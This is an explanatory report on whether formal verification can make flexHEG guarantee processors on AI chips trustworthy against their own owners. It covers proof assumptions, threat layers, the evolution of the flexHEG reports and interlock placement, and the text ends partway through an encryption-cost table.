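# Formal verification of guarantee processors for AI chips

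## AI chips that check their own use, and what a proof can show

A guarantee processor is a small auxiliary computer that would sit beside an AI chip, monitor the data and instructions going in and out, and check them against agreed rules. It is one of the two main parts of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a security system that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The other is a secure enclosure, a physical barrier around both chips that reveals tampering or responds to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms and places flexHEG among those that still need research and development.

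Formal verification uses machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a design meets a precise specification. Engineers have applied it to operating system kernels, processors and cryptographic code. It seems well suited to a guarantee processor, which would be small and open source and which rival governments would have to trust. But proofs about computers usually hold only if nobody interferes with the hardware, and a guarantee processor's owner may be trying to break it.

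### Why governance proposals look to the chip

An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU), built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why regulators might control AI through these chips. Large training jobs are detectable because they occupy thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from a buyer, which is much harder with data or an algorithm. Computing work is also quantifiable, and only a few companies make the chips.

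The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic additions and multiplications. One chip doing 10¹⁵ of these every second would take more than 300 years to reach that threshold, so training at this scale requires many chips. Sixteen thousand of them would take about a week at full speed. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could produce chips at the 14-nanometre generation or finer as of 2023, and only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, that could produce the most advanced logic chips.

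Neither fact is permanent. Ansari points out that China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on machines spread across continents and connected over the ordinary internet.

The thresholds in current law also depend on developers' own reports. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical means of checking those figures. Within one country, a cloud provider that rents out the accelerators could do some of the checking. Finding someone to check is harder between rival states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that major states will not restrain themselves without assurance about their competitors, that full mutual inspection would expose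 military and commercial secrets, and that all the major powers would not trust any one third party to inspect and report only the result. They propose using a device instead, which could sign a statement that a model took less than some number of FLOP to train, without disclosing the exact figure or anything else about the model. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) see the most distinctive advantages of flexHEG in this international setting.

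*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a scheme that does not rely on AI chips to check their own use. It is built from off-the-shelf parts, and no two parties need to trust the same chip. However, somebody must guard the sites, control access to them and inspect how the devices are wired. Petrie and colleagues also expect early flexHEG devices to need occasional physical inspection, so the two approaches are closer than they first appear.

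### The parts, in one training job

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) uses Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters, as its example. Meta's engineers defined the model in PyTorch, a programming framework that can turn the definition into a graph of mathematical operations and divide the work among many accelerators, in this case 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In each server, a general-purpose chip called the host processor sends instructions to the accelerators. Each accelerator keeps its share of the model in high-bandwidth memory beside it, which an H100 can read at about 3 terabytes a second. The accelerator multiplies matrices and sends the results to its neighbours over short, fast links and to the rest of the cluster through a network interface card.

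Most of these components also run firmware, the low-level code that operates a device. Secure boot is a start-up check that lets the device run only firmware carrying the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection also compares the firmware's version with a number stored in secure memory, so that the owner cannot reinstall an old release with a known security flaw.

FlexHEG would add the guarantee processor, with its own firmware, and house it with the accelerator inside the enclosure. To check a limit on training compute, the guarantee processor would count the operations on its own accelerator, exchange counts with the other guarantee processors in the cluster, and sign a certificate of the total. If its firmware also enforces rules, it would halt the job at the limit.

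Hardware at this scale fails often. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and the company traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. Technicians therefore need regular access to the machines, which is hard to reconcile with an enclosure that nobody is supposed to open.

### What a formal proof proves

Formal verification needs a specification, which states precisely what the system must do, and a model, which describes the system mathematically. The model might be program code with an exactly defined meaning or the source description of a circuit. The proof shows that everything the model can do agrees with the specification. A program checks each step of the proof, so a sceptical reader does not have to trust the person who wrote it. The reader still has to trust the assumptions, which are the conditions the proof takes as given.

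A small example shows all of these. Suppose a device may let an accelerator do at most *L* units of work. The device keeps a count *c*, which starts at zero. When a job of size *w* arrives, the device checks whether *c* + *w* ≤ *L*. If so, it runs the job and replaces *c* with *c* + *w*. If not, it blocks the job and leaves *c* unchanged. The specification is that the total work done, *T*, never exceeds *L*.

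The proof shows by induction that *T* = *c* and *c* ≤ *L* at all times. Both hold at the start, when *T* and *c* are zero. Suppose they hold before some job. If the device runs the job, *T* and *c* both grow by *w*, so they stay equal, and the device has already checked that the new *c* is no more than *L*. If the device blocks the job, nothing changes. So both hold after every job, for any number of jobs of any size in any order, whereas testing can cover only a sample of those sequences.

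A real device built this way could still fail, because the proof holds for whole numbers of unlimited size, while a real counter has a fixed number of bits. An 8-bit counter holds values from 0 to 255 and then wraps round to 0. Suppose *L* is 250, *c* is 200, and a job of size 100 arrives. The sum is 300, which the counter stores as 44. Since 44 is less than 250, the job runs, and the true total reaches 300, which is over the limit. If the engineer had modelled 8-bit arithmetic from the start, the proof would have failed at this step. An easy fix is to compare *w* with *L* − *c*, which cannot wrap because *c* never exceeds *L*. Much of the value of verification is in catching rare cases like this, which a tester might never think to try.

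The proof also assumes that the circuit executes each instruction as designed, and a better model of arithmetic does not remove that assumption. The processor carries out the check as a subtraction, a comparison and a conditional jump. An owner who disturbs the supply voltage at the right instant, which is one form of fault injection, may make the processor skip the jump and run the job anyway. An owner who can reach the register that holds *c* could set it to zero; Petrie and Aarne give resetting a FLOP counter as an example of the physical tampering they expect. If *c* is stored in memory that loses its contents without power, unplugging the chip may be enough to restart the count from zero, because the model does not account for power cuts.

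An engineer can put some of this into the model. The model could include power cuts, or allow an attacker to skip any one instruction, and the engineer would then have to design a counter that still works under those conditions. Each extension lets the proof cover something that was previously assumed, but the proof always depends on some assumption about physics.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design similar to this toy, with thousands of small security blocks spread over a chip, each of which checks for up-to-date authorisation. According to Ansari, every block holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and fits into fewer than 40,000 transistors. That is small by the standards of modern chips and should suit a prover. However, Ansari doubts that this limit leaves enough room for glitch detectors and other defences against physical attack. Those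 defences would make the proof's main assumption believable, but they add circuitry that also needs verifying.

### The layers beneath a claim

The trusted computing base of a security claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold, including any parts that no proof covers. If a government receives a signed certificate that a rival's chips have done no more than *L* units of work, that claim depends on at least eight layers.

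| Layer | What it has to do | How the counter could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Define a unit of work and what the limit applies to | The owner splits one training run into several jobs, each under the limit |
| Firmware | Carry out the rule and accept only authorised updates | The owner installs a version without the limit |
| Kernel | Keep the programs on the guarantee processor apart | Another program overwrites *c* |
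| Processor core | Execute each instruction as its manual defines it | A design error makes the comparison wrong in a rare case |
| Cryptography | Keep the signing key secret and signatures unforgeable | The owner signs a false certificate |
| Measurements | Report the work the accelerator really did | A job of size 100 arrives labelled as 10 |
| Enclosure | Keep tools away from the chips, or reveal or respond to a breach | The owner writes a zero into the register |
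| Manufactured silicon | Match the design that engineers proved | The factory adds a circuit that clears *c* on a secret signal |

The kernel here is the core of an operating system. (GPU programmers use the same word for the small programs that an accelerator runs.)

An engineer can write down the first five layers in full, as text, code or a circuit description, so it is at least possible to try to prove things about them. Measurements are only partly open to proof, because the counting logic is code but the number it counts may come from a sensor or from an unverified accelerator. The last two layers are physical objects, which people have to check by testing and inspection. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study of how to check what a factory has made, concludes that no single existing countermeasure gives sufficient protection.

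A side channel is information that leaks through timing, power consumption or some other physical effect of a computation. A processor may compute a signature exactly as proved while its power draw reveals the secret key. Ansari judges that anyone with commercially available tools could carry out power-analysis attacks on compact cryptographic circuits.

### When the owner is the attacker

Computer security mostly protects a machine's owner from other people, but a chip that checks its own use must be secured against its owner. Game publishers face a milder version of this problem, and many multiplayer games now rely on a security chip in the player's own computer to prevent cheating. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives this example and adds that commercial versions of such technology are not usually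 designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Ansari likewise notes that confidential computing, the current technology for shielding data from a machine's own operator, generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

The owner of an AI chip has it for years, can buy spares to cut open, and can wait for better tools. A state that owns one also has laboratories for this kind of work and may have helped design or make the device. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state putting hundreds of specialists on a secret attempt, and thousands once it stops caring about secrecy.

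Whether a chip's owner cares about secrecy matters a great deal. Cryptographers had usually assumed that a dishonest party either follows the rules while trying to learn too much, or breaks them in any way it likes. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* added an intermediate case, a party that will cheat by any available method but does not want to be caught. For AI chips, a covert adversary is an owner who must cheat without detection. Volkswagen acted as a covert adversary in its emissions fraud, in which dozens of employees helped make technical changes that let cars pass tests they should have failed. An overt adversary is an owner who does not mind being seen to break the rules, such as a state that has decided to abandon a treaty.

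Covert and overt adversaries call for different defences. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay that applies the covert model to states in an AI agreement, says deterrence requires the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught to exceed the expected gain. If a state would lose twenty times what it hopes to gain, a detection chance of just over 5% is enough, and a tamper-evident enclosure with occasional inspections might provide that. This condition is little use against an overt adversary, who has already accepted the consequences of getting caught. The device then has to be tamper-responsive, erasing its keys or disabling the accelerator before the attack succeeds. A state may be a covert adversary for years and become an overt one on the day it leaves the agreement, with the same chips in its data centres.

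## The flexHEG reports: what they would verify and what they would trust

The idea of flexHEG began with David "davidad" Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. According to an appendix to Petrie and colleagues' 2025 overview, his original device would have enforced internationally agreed rules entirely by itself. It would have had no software bugs, and no physical tampering could have defeated it. No authority would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was.

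Formal verification is meant to produce software without bugs. But the documents that turned Dalrymple's idea into a proposal mention proof only a few times, and by 2025 the proposal no longer required a bug-free device.

### From a memo to a three-part report

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short, unsigned memo from August 2024, sets two conditions. First, there must be no technically viable way to bypass the device's checks without permanently disabling the chip, even by highly sophisticated tampering. Second, governments must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware, so the checker has to be a general-purpose computer.

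The memo divides the device into a processor, its inputs, tamper detection with a means of disabling the chip, and an offline power source, which the tamper sensors need to keep working. One option in the memo is a circuit that needs power to keep a charge of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, from igniting. Cutting the power would then destroy the chip. The memo claims that checks this strong would make chip registries, geolocation and even human inspections unnecessary. It does not cover the security of the assembly chain.

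The interim report followed on 23 August 2024. James Petrie wrote it with Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and with Dalrymple and Nora Ammann of ARIA. It expands the memo's conditions into ten properties and eight constraints, and puts the checker on a separate chip. Petrie and colleagues thought a separate chip would be easier to audit than a block inside a closed-source accelerator, especially for a country with little insight into how the accelerator was designed. But with this design, someone who intercepts accelerators before assembly gets unrestricted chips, unless each accelerator is cryptographically paired with one checker and cannot run without it.

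ARIA then commissioned the three-part report of April 2025. The same four people wrote the overview, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the parts on technical options and international security. The report renamed the "secure processor" the "guarantee processor" and widened the definition of flexHEG. The main design of 2024 enforced rules and disabled the accelerator if anyone opened the enclosure. In the 2025 version, an owner can use the device only to prove claims about how the chips have been used, self-disablement is optional, and several accelerators can share one enclosure and one guarantee processor.

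The writers had also become less confident. In the interim report, they were unsure whether a state could break into the best existing enclosures. Eight months later, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could. The interim report describes automatic checking of complex workloads as a large but "entirely solvable" software engineering problem, whereas the overview calls fully automatic checking on the device unlikely to be feasible. The memo expresses hope of making inspections unnecessary, but the overview describes them as a practical necessity for early devices. Inspectors need to know where the devices are, so the registry is needed again too.

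### Why the writers gave up the bug-free device

One reason Petrie and colleagues give in the overview is that many rules are hard to state precisely. Malicious intent, for example, is not a property of a computation, so a chip used to search for security holes in a program cannot detect whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. Many safety properties of AI models are also too vague for a device to test automatically while somebody is trying to fool it. Formal verification cannot help with these rules because they have no specification yet.

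Their argument from trust is weaker. Dalrymple's device would require everyone to believe that the checks, the update mechanism and the tamper protections were all essentially flawless, and Petrie and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could justify such trust before the technology was widely used. The overview does not separate the enclosure from the firmware. The argument seems right for the enclosure, because people come to trust an enclosure as it survives attacks. It is less convincing for firmware, because a proof about a program is as good when the engineers finish it as it is after ten years of use, provided its assumptions hold.

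In the original vision, Dalrymple also wanted the first ruleset to restrict all later ones, so that no future majority of governments could use the chips for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues point out that this would require a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions of terms such as "phoning home" and "backdoor" in that language, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can ever update.

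The definitions are hard to get right. Suppose the permanent layer rejects any update that would make the device send data to an authority. A government could propose an update that sends nothing but stops the chip every three months unless the owner obtains a new licence, and then grant licences only to owners who hand over their logs. The update would pass the test, but owners would still have to give the government their data. A broader definition that prohibited all licences would block this update, but it would also block the ordinary licences that the reports propose using to keep devices up to date. An engineer could prove that the permanent layer enforces either definition perfectly, but the proof would not show which definition the parties should have chosen.

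However, a proof would be worth the most in a layer that nobody can update, since any mistake there lasts as long as the chip. The same applies to the reports' "baseline ruleset", a minimal set of permissions to which a device could always revert, such as unrestricted use in small clusters. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could patch a security flaw in this fallback without the users' cooperation. An owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to cooperate. Petrie and Aarne treat this as a reason for caution about baseline rulesets, but do not consider proving one correct before the chips leave the factory.

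### Where formal verification comes up

These reports often use the word "verification", but nearly always to mean that one party checks another's claim about how it has used its chips. Machine-checked proof comes up much less often, and the memo does not mention it. The memo does call for "cryptographically certified" firmware, but a cryptographic signature only shows who approved the code, so signed code may still be wrong.

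The interim report requires a secure processor "without flaws or debugging logic that could be exploited", and a footnote adds that formal verification "may be useful here". In a table assessing the design, Petrie and colleagues write that formal verification, red-teaming (hired experts attack the system) and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) can all help identify weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without opening the device.

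A proof that no message can overflow a memory buffer covers every message, whereas a red team that finds nothing leaves open the possibility that a better team would have found a flaw. This difference matters most when the attacker is a state. Petrie and Aarne note that a state that finds one flaw in the flexHEG logic may be able to exploit it across its whole fleet of accelerators.

The 2025 overview does not use the term "formal verification", and the technical report mentions it twice in passing. One mention is in a survey of existing processors that could do the guarantee processor's job. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small cores on each GPU, based on the open RISC-V instruction set, and Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on these "appears to be formally verified". They like these cores mainly because the cores have direct access to the state of the chip and would be hard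 to tamper with, being on the same piece of silicon. They also say that such designs are generally proprietary. The main advantage of a proof is that a sceptic can rerun it, but a rival government without the code and the proof would have to trust the manufacturer.

The other remark, in an appendix on threats, is that a state that expects to be bound by an agreement may help design the devices that enforce it, and could plant subtle weaknesses in them, "particularly in complex components that resist formal verification methods". Petrie and Aarne give the examples of an enclosure that a specific kind of laser attack can defeat, and a component on the accelerator's data path with an electrical coupling that an attacker can exploit under certain conditions. The remark implies that simpler components might be open to proof and therefore harder to sabotage, but Petrie and Aarne do not develop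 the point. Even for a simple digital circuit, though, the usual mathematical model leaves out the physical effects in both examples, lasers and stray electrical coupling.

The same appendix lists six types of attack, and a proof would help with some of them more than others. It could rule out many firmware bugs. It could also expose a backdoor that violates the specification if the backdoor is in the published design, but not if a factory adds it later. If the developers specified the guarantee logic badly, the proof would succeed and the attack would still work. A proof would not stop someone from resetting the device's counter with laboratory tools or stealing the keys of the people who authorise updates. The last attack is a hidden bridge between two clusters that are supposed to be separate. A proof could show that each device sends readable data only to approved partners, which would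 make the bridge much less useful, but only while the devices' keys stay secret.

### What the reports rely on instead

Trust in the guarantee processor would depend mainly on openness. Its design and the code that checks the rules would be public, and owners could compile firmware updates from the source themselves. Auditors could compare the published design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and colleagues imagine that, at a later stage, experts from rival states would review every design decision together, investigate anything that nobody can justify, and take sample components apart to see whether they match the documents.

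The reports also suggest that AI systems could write the software that checks complex workloads, and that other AI systems could scrutinise it using at least as much computing power. This has the same limitation as human review, because a second AI may miss the first one's mistakes or may itself have been tampered with. Formal proof would be a natural addition because nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, though people would still have to read the specification.

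For the hardware, Petrie and colleagues favour field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The configuration can be public, and the chip's regular structure may make physical inspection easier. Users can also choose among several configurations that do the same job in different ways, so a factory that wanted to add a malicious circuit would not know which part of the chip to attack. Petrie and colleagues leave open whether there is any good reason not to use three FPGAs and take a majority vote of their outputs. One drawback of FPGAs is that the circuit is itself data, which the device has to protect from the owner along with the firmware.

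With voting, three manufacturers each supply a guarantee processor, all three processors run the same instructions, and the device follows the majority. Makers of safety-critical electronics use a similar arrangement to survive random faults. If each manufacturer independently has a 10% chance of being under hostile control, a device with one processor has a 10% chance of being compromised. A device with three is compromised only if at least two manufacturers are, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The real benefit could be smaller, because one government might influence several manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne add that more processors may increase the risk of sabotage, since a single compromised one might be enough to disrupt the chip's use.

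Voting does not protect against a mistake that all the processors share. If all three used the 8-bit counter described earlier, their counters would wrap round together and all three would vote to run a job that breaks the limit. Formal verification would catch this mistake. It would not detect that one factory had built something other than the verified design, but voting could. An attacker who controls the circuit that counts the votes does not need to corrupt any of the processors. That circuit would be very small, which makes it a good candidate for proof.

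Beyond the device itself, the reports rely on inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Petrie and Aarne think a flexHEG device need not resist every possible attack, as long as circumventing it is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating less attractive without perfect verification. The example is odd, because the convention has no inspection regime and the Soviet Union violated it with a huge secret weapons programme. The general point is still reasonable, and it helps to explain why the reports give proof so little attention. If deterrence is the goal, a few remaining bugs may be tolerable, as long as none of them lets an owner easily cheat on every chip at once.

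The table below covers the memo, the interim report, the overview and the technical report.

| Layer | What the reports propose | Where they mention proof | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Limits on training compute and other properties, checked against a record of the computation | Nowhere, although restrictions on future rules would need a formal language | That the rule captures what the parties meant |
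| Firmware | Public code, secure boot, rollback protection, and updates that need several signatures | The 2024 footnote and assessment; the 2025 remark on Nvidia | Reviewers and testers, who may miss a bug, and the people who sign updates |
| Kernel | No operating system among the listed requirements | Nowhere | Whatever keeps programs apart |
| Processor core | An existing open design or FPGAs, possibly three processors that vote | The 2024 footnote, which covers the whole processor | Any design that the processors share, and the circuit that counts votes |
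| Cryptography | Hardware that resists side channels; signatures that quantum computers cannot forge | Nowhere | The implementation, the random numbers and the storage of keys |
| Measurements | Access to the accelerator's data path, recomputation of random samples, power readings | The 2025 appendix, as an example of what may resist proof | The accelerator's own reports, wherever nothing rechecks them |
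| Enclosure | A conductive mesh with sensors, or seals and cameras | The 2025 appendix, again as an example of what may resist proof | The sensors, the seals and the inspectors |
| Manufactured silicon | Scans of random chips, several manufacturers, monitoring of the supply chain | Nowhere | Chips that nobody scans, and details that a scan cannot show |

### The development plan

Petrie and Aarne outline a development effort that would cost between $10 million and $100 million and would not depend on the companies that design accelerators. They divide it into four projects, followed by work to combine the results.

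| Project | Estimated effort in person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 to study existing chips, 10–40 to design a new one |
| Accurate record of what the accelerators computed | About 20 for the description language and checks, about 4 for translation tools |
| Automatic checking of rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for sophisticated ones |

The estimates total 52 to 92 person-years, or somewhat more, before integration. None of the projects' deliverables include a formal proof. Under the plan for the guarantee processor, people skilled in chip design and analysis would publish an open-source design, have it manufactured and, if possible, invite red teams and auditors to examine it.

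The required features would also make a proof harder. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor because it can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator. But they would like it to be fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, though they say less could be workable. For a version inside a network card, they would also like it to encrypt 800 gigabits of data a second. They also list storage for months of logs, protection against voltage glitches and the ability to read the accelerator's memory directly. Together, these features would make the processor far bigger than the counter in the earlier example. To simplify auditing, Petrie and Aarne suggest using only a submodule of a larger component for flexHEG. The same division would suit a proof, which could concentrate on the part that holds the keys and decides whether a job may run.

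Petrie and Aarne prefer to record computations by having the developer declare each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor recompute a random sample of the results. The developer could instead submit the whole program in advance. One obstacle they mention is Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation that no general method can decide every interesting question about what an arbitrary program will do. They are unsure how much this matters for AI workloads, but a log of what the accelerators actually did avoids the problem.

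A large cluster would produce more log data than any single guarantee processor could keep. By the flexHEG reports' rough estimate, an accelerator may run ten small programs a second, each of which takes about a kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce a gigabyte of log every second, and a cluster of a million would produce it faster than a solid-state drive can write. For most rules, the check would therefore have to run across many devices at once. That makes verification much harder, because a specification for a distributed system has to cover messages that arrive late and devices that fail halfway through.

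The schedule is tight as well. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. They expect deployment within two to four years of April 2025, so between 2027 and 2029, if integration with existing hardware is straightforward. They estimate that if manufacturers have to build flexHEG into new accelerators, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Engineers who wanted to prove the design correct would have to do so in the same period, while it was still changing.

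### Prototypes and money

The 2024 memo set a target of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It uses the technology readiness scale, which runs from level 1 (a basic principle) to level 9 (a system in operation). Its colour code for the components runs from level 2 to level 6, and the aim was to bring every component to at least level 7, which usually means a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The memo was not a funding call, but its writers expected one or more funders to open calls soon and invited teams to send short expressions of interest.

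Work on a simpler demonstration was already under way. According to Petrie and colleagues, it would use off-the-shelf components with open-source hardware and software, and would cost less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They meant it as a starting point for other researchers and a concrete example for discussions with interested groups. They did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

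By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could take high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power consumption. Petrie and Aarne favor power readings because they are difficult to falsify without physical modifications and could help identify what kind of work a chip is doing. However, the main proposal involves more than measuring from outside. The interim report had listed bolt-on power monitors as an alternative to its preferred design, which would have access to communications and memory and could therefore support more sophisticated rules. A power monitor tests the measurement layer but doesn't address most of the questions about a provable guarantee processor.

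Petrie and colleagues hoped that much of the technology's longer-term funding would result from two other forces, one of which was American export policy. In January 2025 the United States had announced a framework that required extensive security measures in some foreign data centres, and the overview suggests adding tamper protection and location checks to such requirements. In May 2025, a month after the report's date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

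The other force is commercial demand for protection against AI model theft, which has already led Nvidia to offer encryption for work on a single GPU and Amazon to develop network cards that would encrypt all traffic between servers. These products could supply the encryption and attestation that flexHEG needs. But a company worried about thieves has little reason to pay for three processors from different manufacturers, or for a design that a rival government can check. The closest commercial starting points are OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for the small security processors that check a machine's firmware as it starts. Petrie and colleagues recommend extending one of them into a guarantee processor, and would also like Nvidia to publish the design of the management processor already in its GPUs.

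## The interlock: does every computation pass the checker?

A guarantee processor can apply its rules only to data that reaches it. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour a design with an interlock, a component on the accelerator's data path that serves as the only way in for data and instructions. The guarantee processor can read what passes through the interlock and block it if a rule requires. If the interlock is the only way in, an owner cannot run anything on the accelerator without going through the guarantee processor. But the version that outsiders could most easily build, inside a network card, leaves several other ways in.

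### Three conditions from 1972

Security engineers have had a test for this kind of checker since the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that one of them might write a program to take control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's answer, centered on the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

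Anderson requires the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to check every access, and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The study then applies these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file, the program had to call GCOS, and most of GCOS ran with that confinement switched off, even though it was working on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS itself is counted as the checker, then the checker had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Anderson concludes that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must also be tamper-proof and small.

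This rule is awkward for flexHEG because anything that can move data or do work without passing through the interlock becomes part of the trusted computing base, including the accelerator itself.

The panel assumed physical security and working hardware. In 1972, "tamper-proof" meant that a user's program could not alter the monitor. The owner of a flexHEG device may also attack it with laboratory tools, which the enclosure has to keep out. The interlock still has to resist tampering by software. PCIe, the standard connection between chips in a server, can let devices read and write each other's memory, so the interlock would have to refuse any write from the host processor or the accelerator to the memory that holds its rules and keys. An engineer could state that requirement exactly and try to prove that the design meets it.

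### What passes through a network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising component for third parties to modify. Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, is a good test of the idea. Its basic unit contains two accelerators, a host processor and two network cards. Fast links called NVLink connect every accelerator to switches inside the rack, so any of the 72 can exchange data with any other. The network cards connect the rack to other racks.

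When a developer trains one model on many racks, each rack works out changes to the model from its share of the data, and the racks then combine their changes by sending them through the cards. An interlock there could record which devices exchanged how much data, encrypt the data so that only approved devices can read it, and block all other traffic. Monitoring this traffic is valuable because the flow of data between accelerators reveals much more about the job than the activity of any single accelerator. As Petrie and Aarne point out, each accelerator on its own may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

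Neither NVLink traffic nor the instructions that a host processor sends to the accelerators beside it go through the cards. A developer could therefore run a whole job inside one rack, and the interlock would register little more than the input data and the results. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 72 accelerators would need more than four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so developers could not hide the largest training runs this way. But the accelerators could do a tenth as much in about five months, and Blackwell chips are faster than the rate assumed here.

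Data can also leave the rack through a front-end network, which carries internet traffic and stored data such as snapshots of the model, and through a management network. If only the main network had interlocks, an owner might pass changes to the model between racks through shared storage. Some network switches also do arithmetic on data in transit, such as adding up the changes from many accelerators. They cannot do this to encrypted data without the keys, so Petrie and Aarne conclude that such switches would also have to become flexHEG devices.

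The card could read an accelerator's high-bandwidth memory directly over PCIe to find out what happens inside the accelerator. But those reads pass through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might be able to spoof them. This is the GCOS problem again, because the check doesn't cover the components that deliver the data, and the owner controls them. Nvidia's current confidential computing system also blocks such reads by third-party devices, so Nvidia might have to change it.

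Genuine network traffic may make spoofing harder. If an accelerator sends a result to another rack, the memory contents that the card reads should produce that result. Petrie and Aarne list as an open question how hard it would be to falsify the whole record of a computation while the network traffic stays accurate. A job that never leaves its rack would provide little traffic to compare.

Even a perfect interlock in this position would control communication rather than computation. Anderson's monitor likewise controlled whether a user could read a file but not what the user then calculated from it. An interlock in a network card is well suited to rules about which devices may exchange data, such as a maximum cluster size, provided it covers every exit. A limit on computing work is harder to enforce from there because most of the work happens between messages.

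### On the die, in memory or in the card

Petrie and Aarne discuss several other places for the checker.

| Place | What the checker could observe directly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Signals and state inside the chip | The chip's designer has to build it in, and outsiders would find it hard to audit |
| High-bandwidth memory | Everything the accelerator stores there | Today's memory has little or no programmable logic, and some results never leave the die |
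| Network card | Traffic between servers or racks | Work inside a server or rack bypasses it |
| Server management module | Power use and other readings from the board | It is not on the main data path, so its readings are easier to spoof |

The checker is most secure on the same die as the accelerator. To alter a signal there, an owner probably needs equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and rewires circuits at microscopic scale. Accelerators are also harder to divert before they have a checker, because the factory makes both as one piece. Putting the checker in memory is an attractive compromise. All leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, and manufacturers such as Samsung are trying to add processors to it. A checker there could take snapshots and recheck results without relying on the accelerator to supply the data.

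However, a checker nearer the arithmetic has to work faster. An H100 can exchange about 128 gigabytes a second with the wider network over PCIe, 900 over NVLink and 3,000 with its memory. Moving the interlock from the network connection to the memory closes many of the gaps in mediation, but it multiplies the data the interlock must handle by more than 20. This makes it harder to meet both of Anderson's requirements, that the check always be invoked and that the checker be small.

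Petrie and Aarne's precedent for using the network card is Nitro, a system from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. AWS rents out servers, and Nitro moves sensitive jobs off the processor that runs customers' software. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, Nitro cards have their own Amazon-designed chips and firmware. They are physically separate from the server's main board, but usually share its enclosure, power supply and PCIe connections. One component, the Nitro Controller, is the only management interface between the server and the outside, and AWS states that it logs every action and authenticates every request. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that Nitro components wait for commands and return results, and never initiate outbound communication in normal operation. A guarantee processor that must not secretly report on its owner could follow the same rule, which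 is precise enough to specify and prove.

Nitro is good evidence that a cloud company can run a security boundary in its network cards. It is weaker evidence for flexHEG, because AWS owns the cards and uses them mainly to guard against its customers. AWS also claims that the design eliminates administrator access to the servers, which would protect customers from AWS staff. But AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes the system as operating within the company's wider security controls, and a flexHEG device could not rely on its owner's controls.

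Rama (2024) reported that AWS planned to integrate Nitro with Nvidia's Blackwell racks and extend its encryption to accelerators. This would put a custom security card about where Petrie and Aarne want one. Encryption protects data in transit but does not check what the accelerators compute.

### What the encryption costs

If the interlock has to encrypt everything that passes, it needs a lot of dedicated hardware. Petrie and Aarne base their estimate on AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts data and lets the receiver detect alterations. They assume about 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for detecting alterations. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit integers, so processing NVLink traffic at 900 × 10⁹ bytes a second would take 900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵), or 3.4%, of its computing power.

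| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Operations per second | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |
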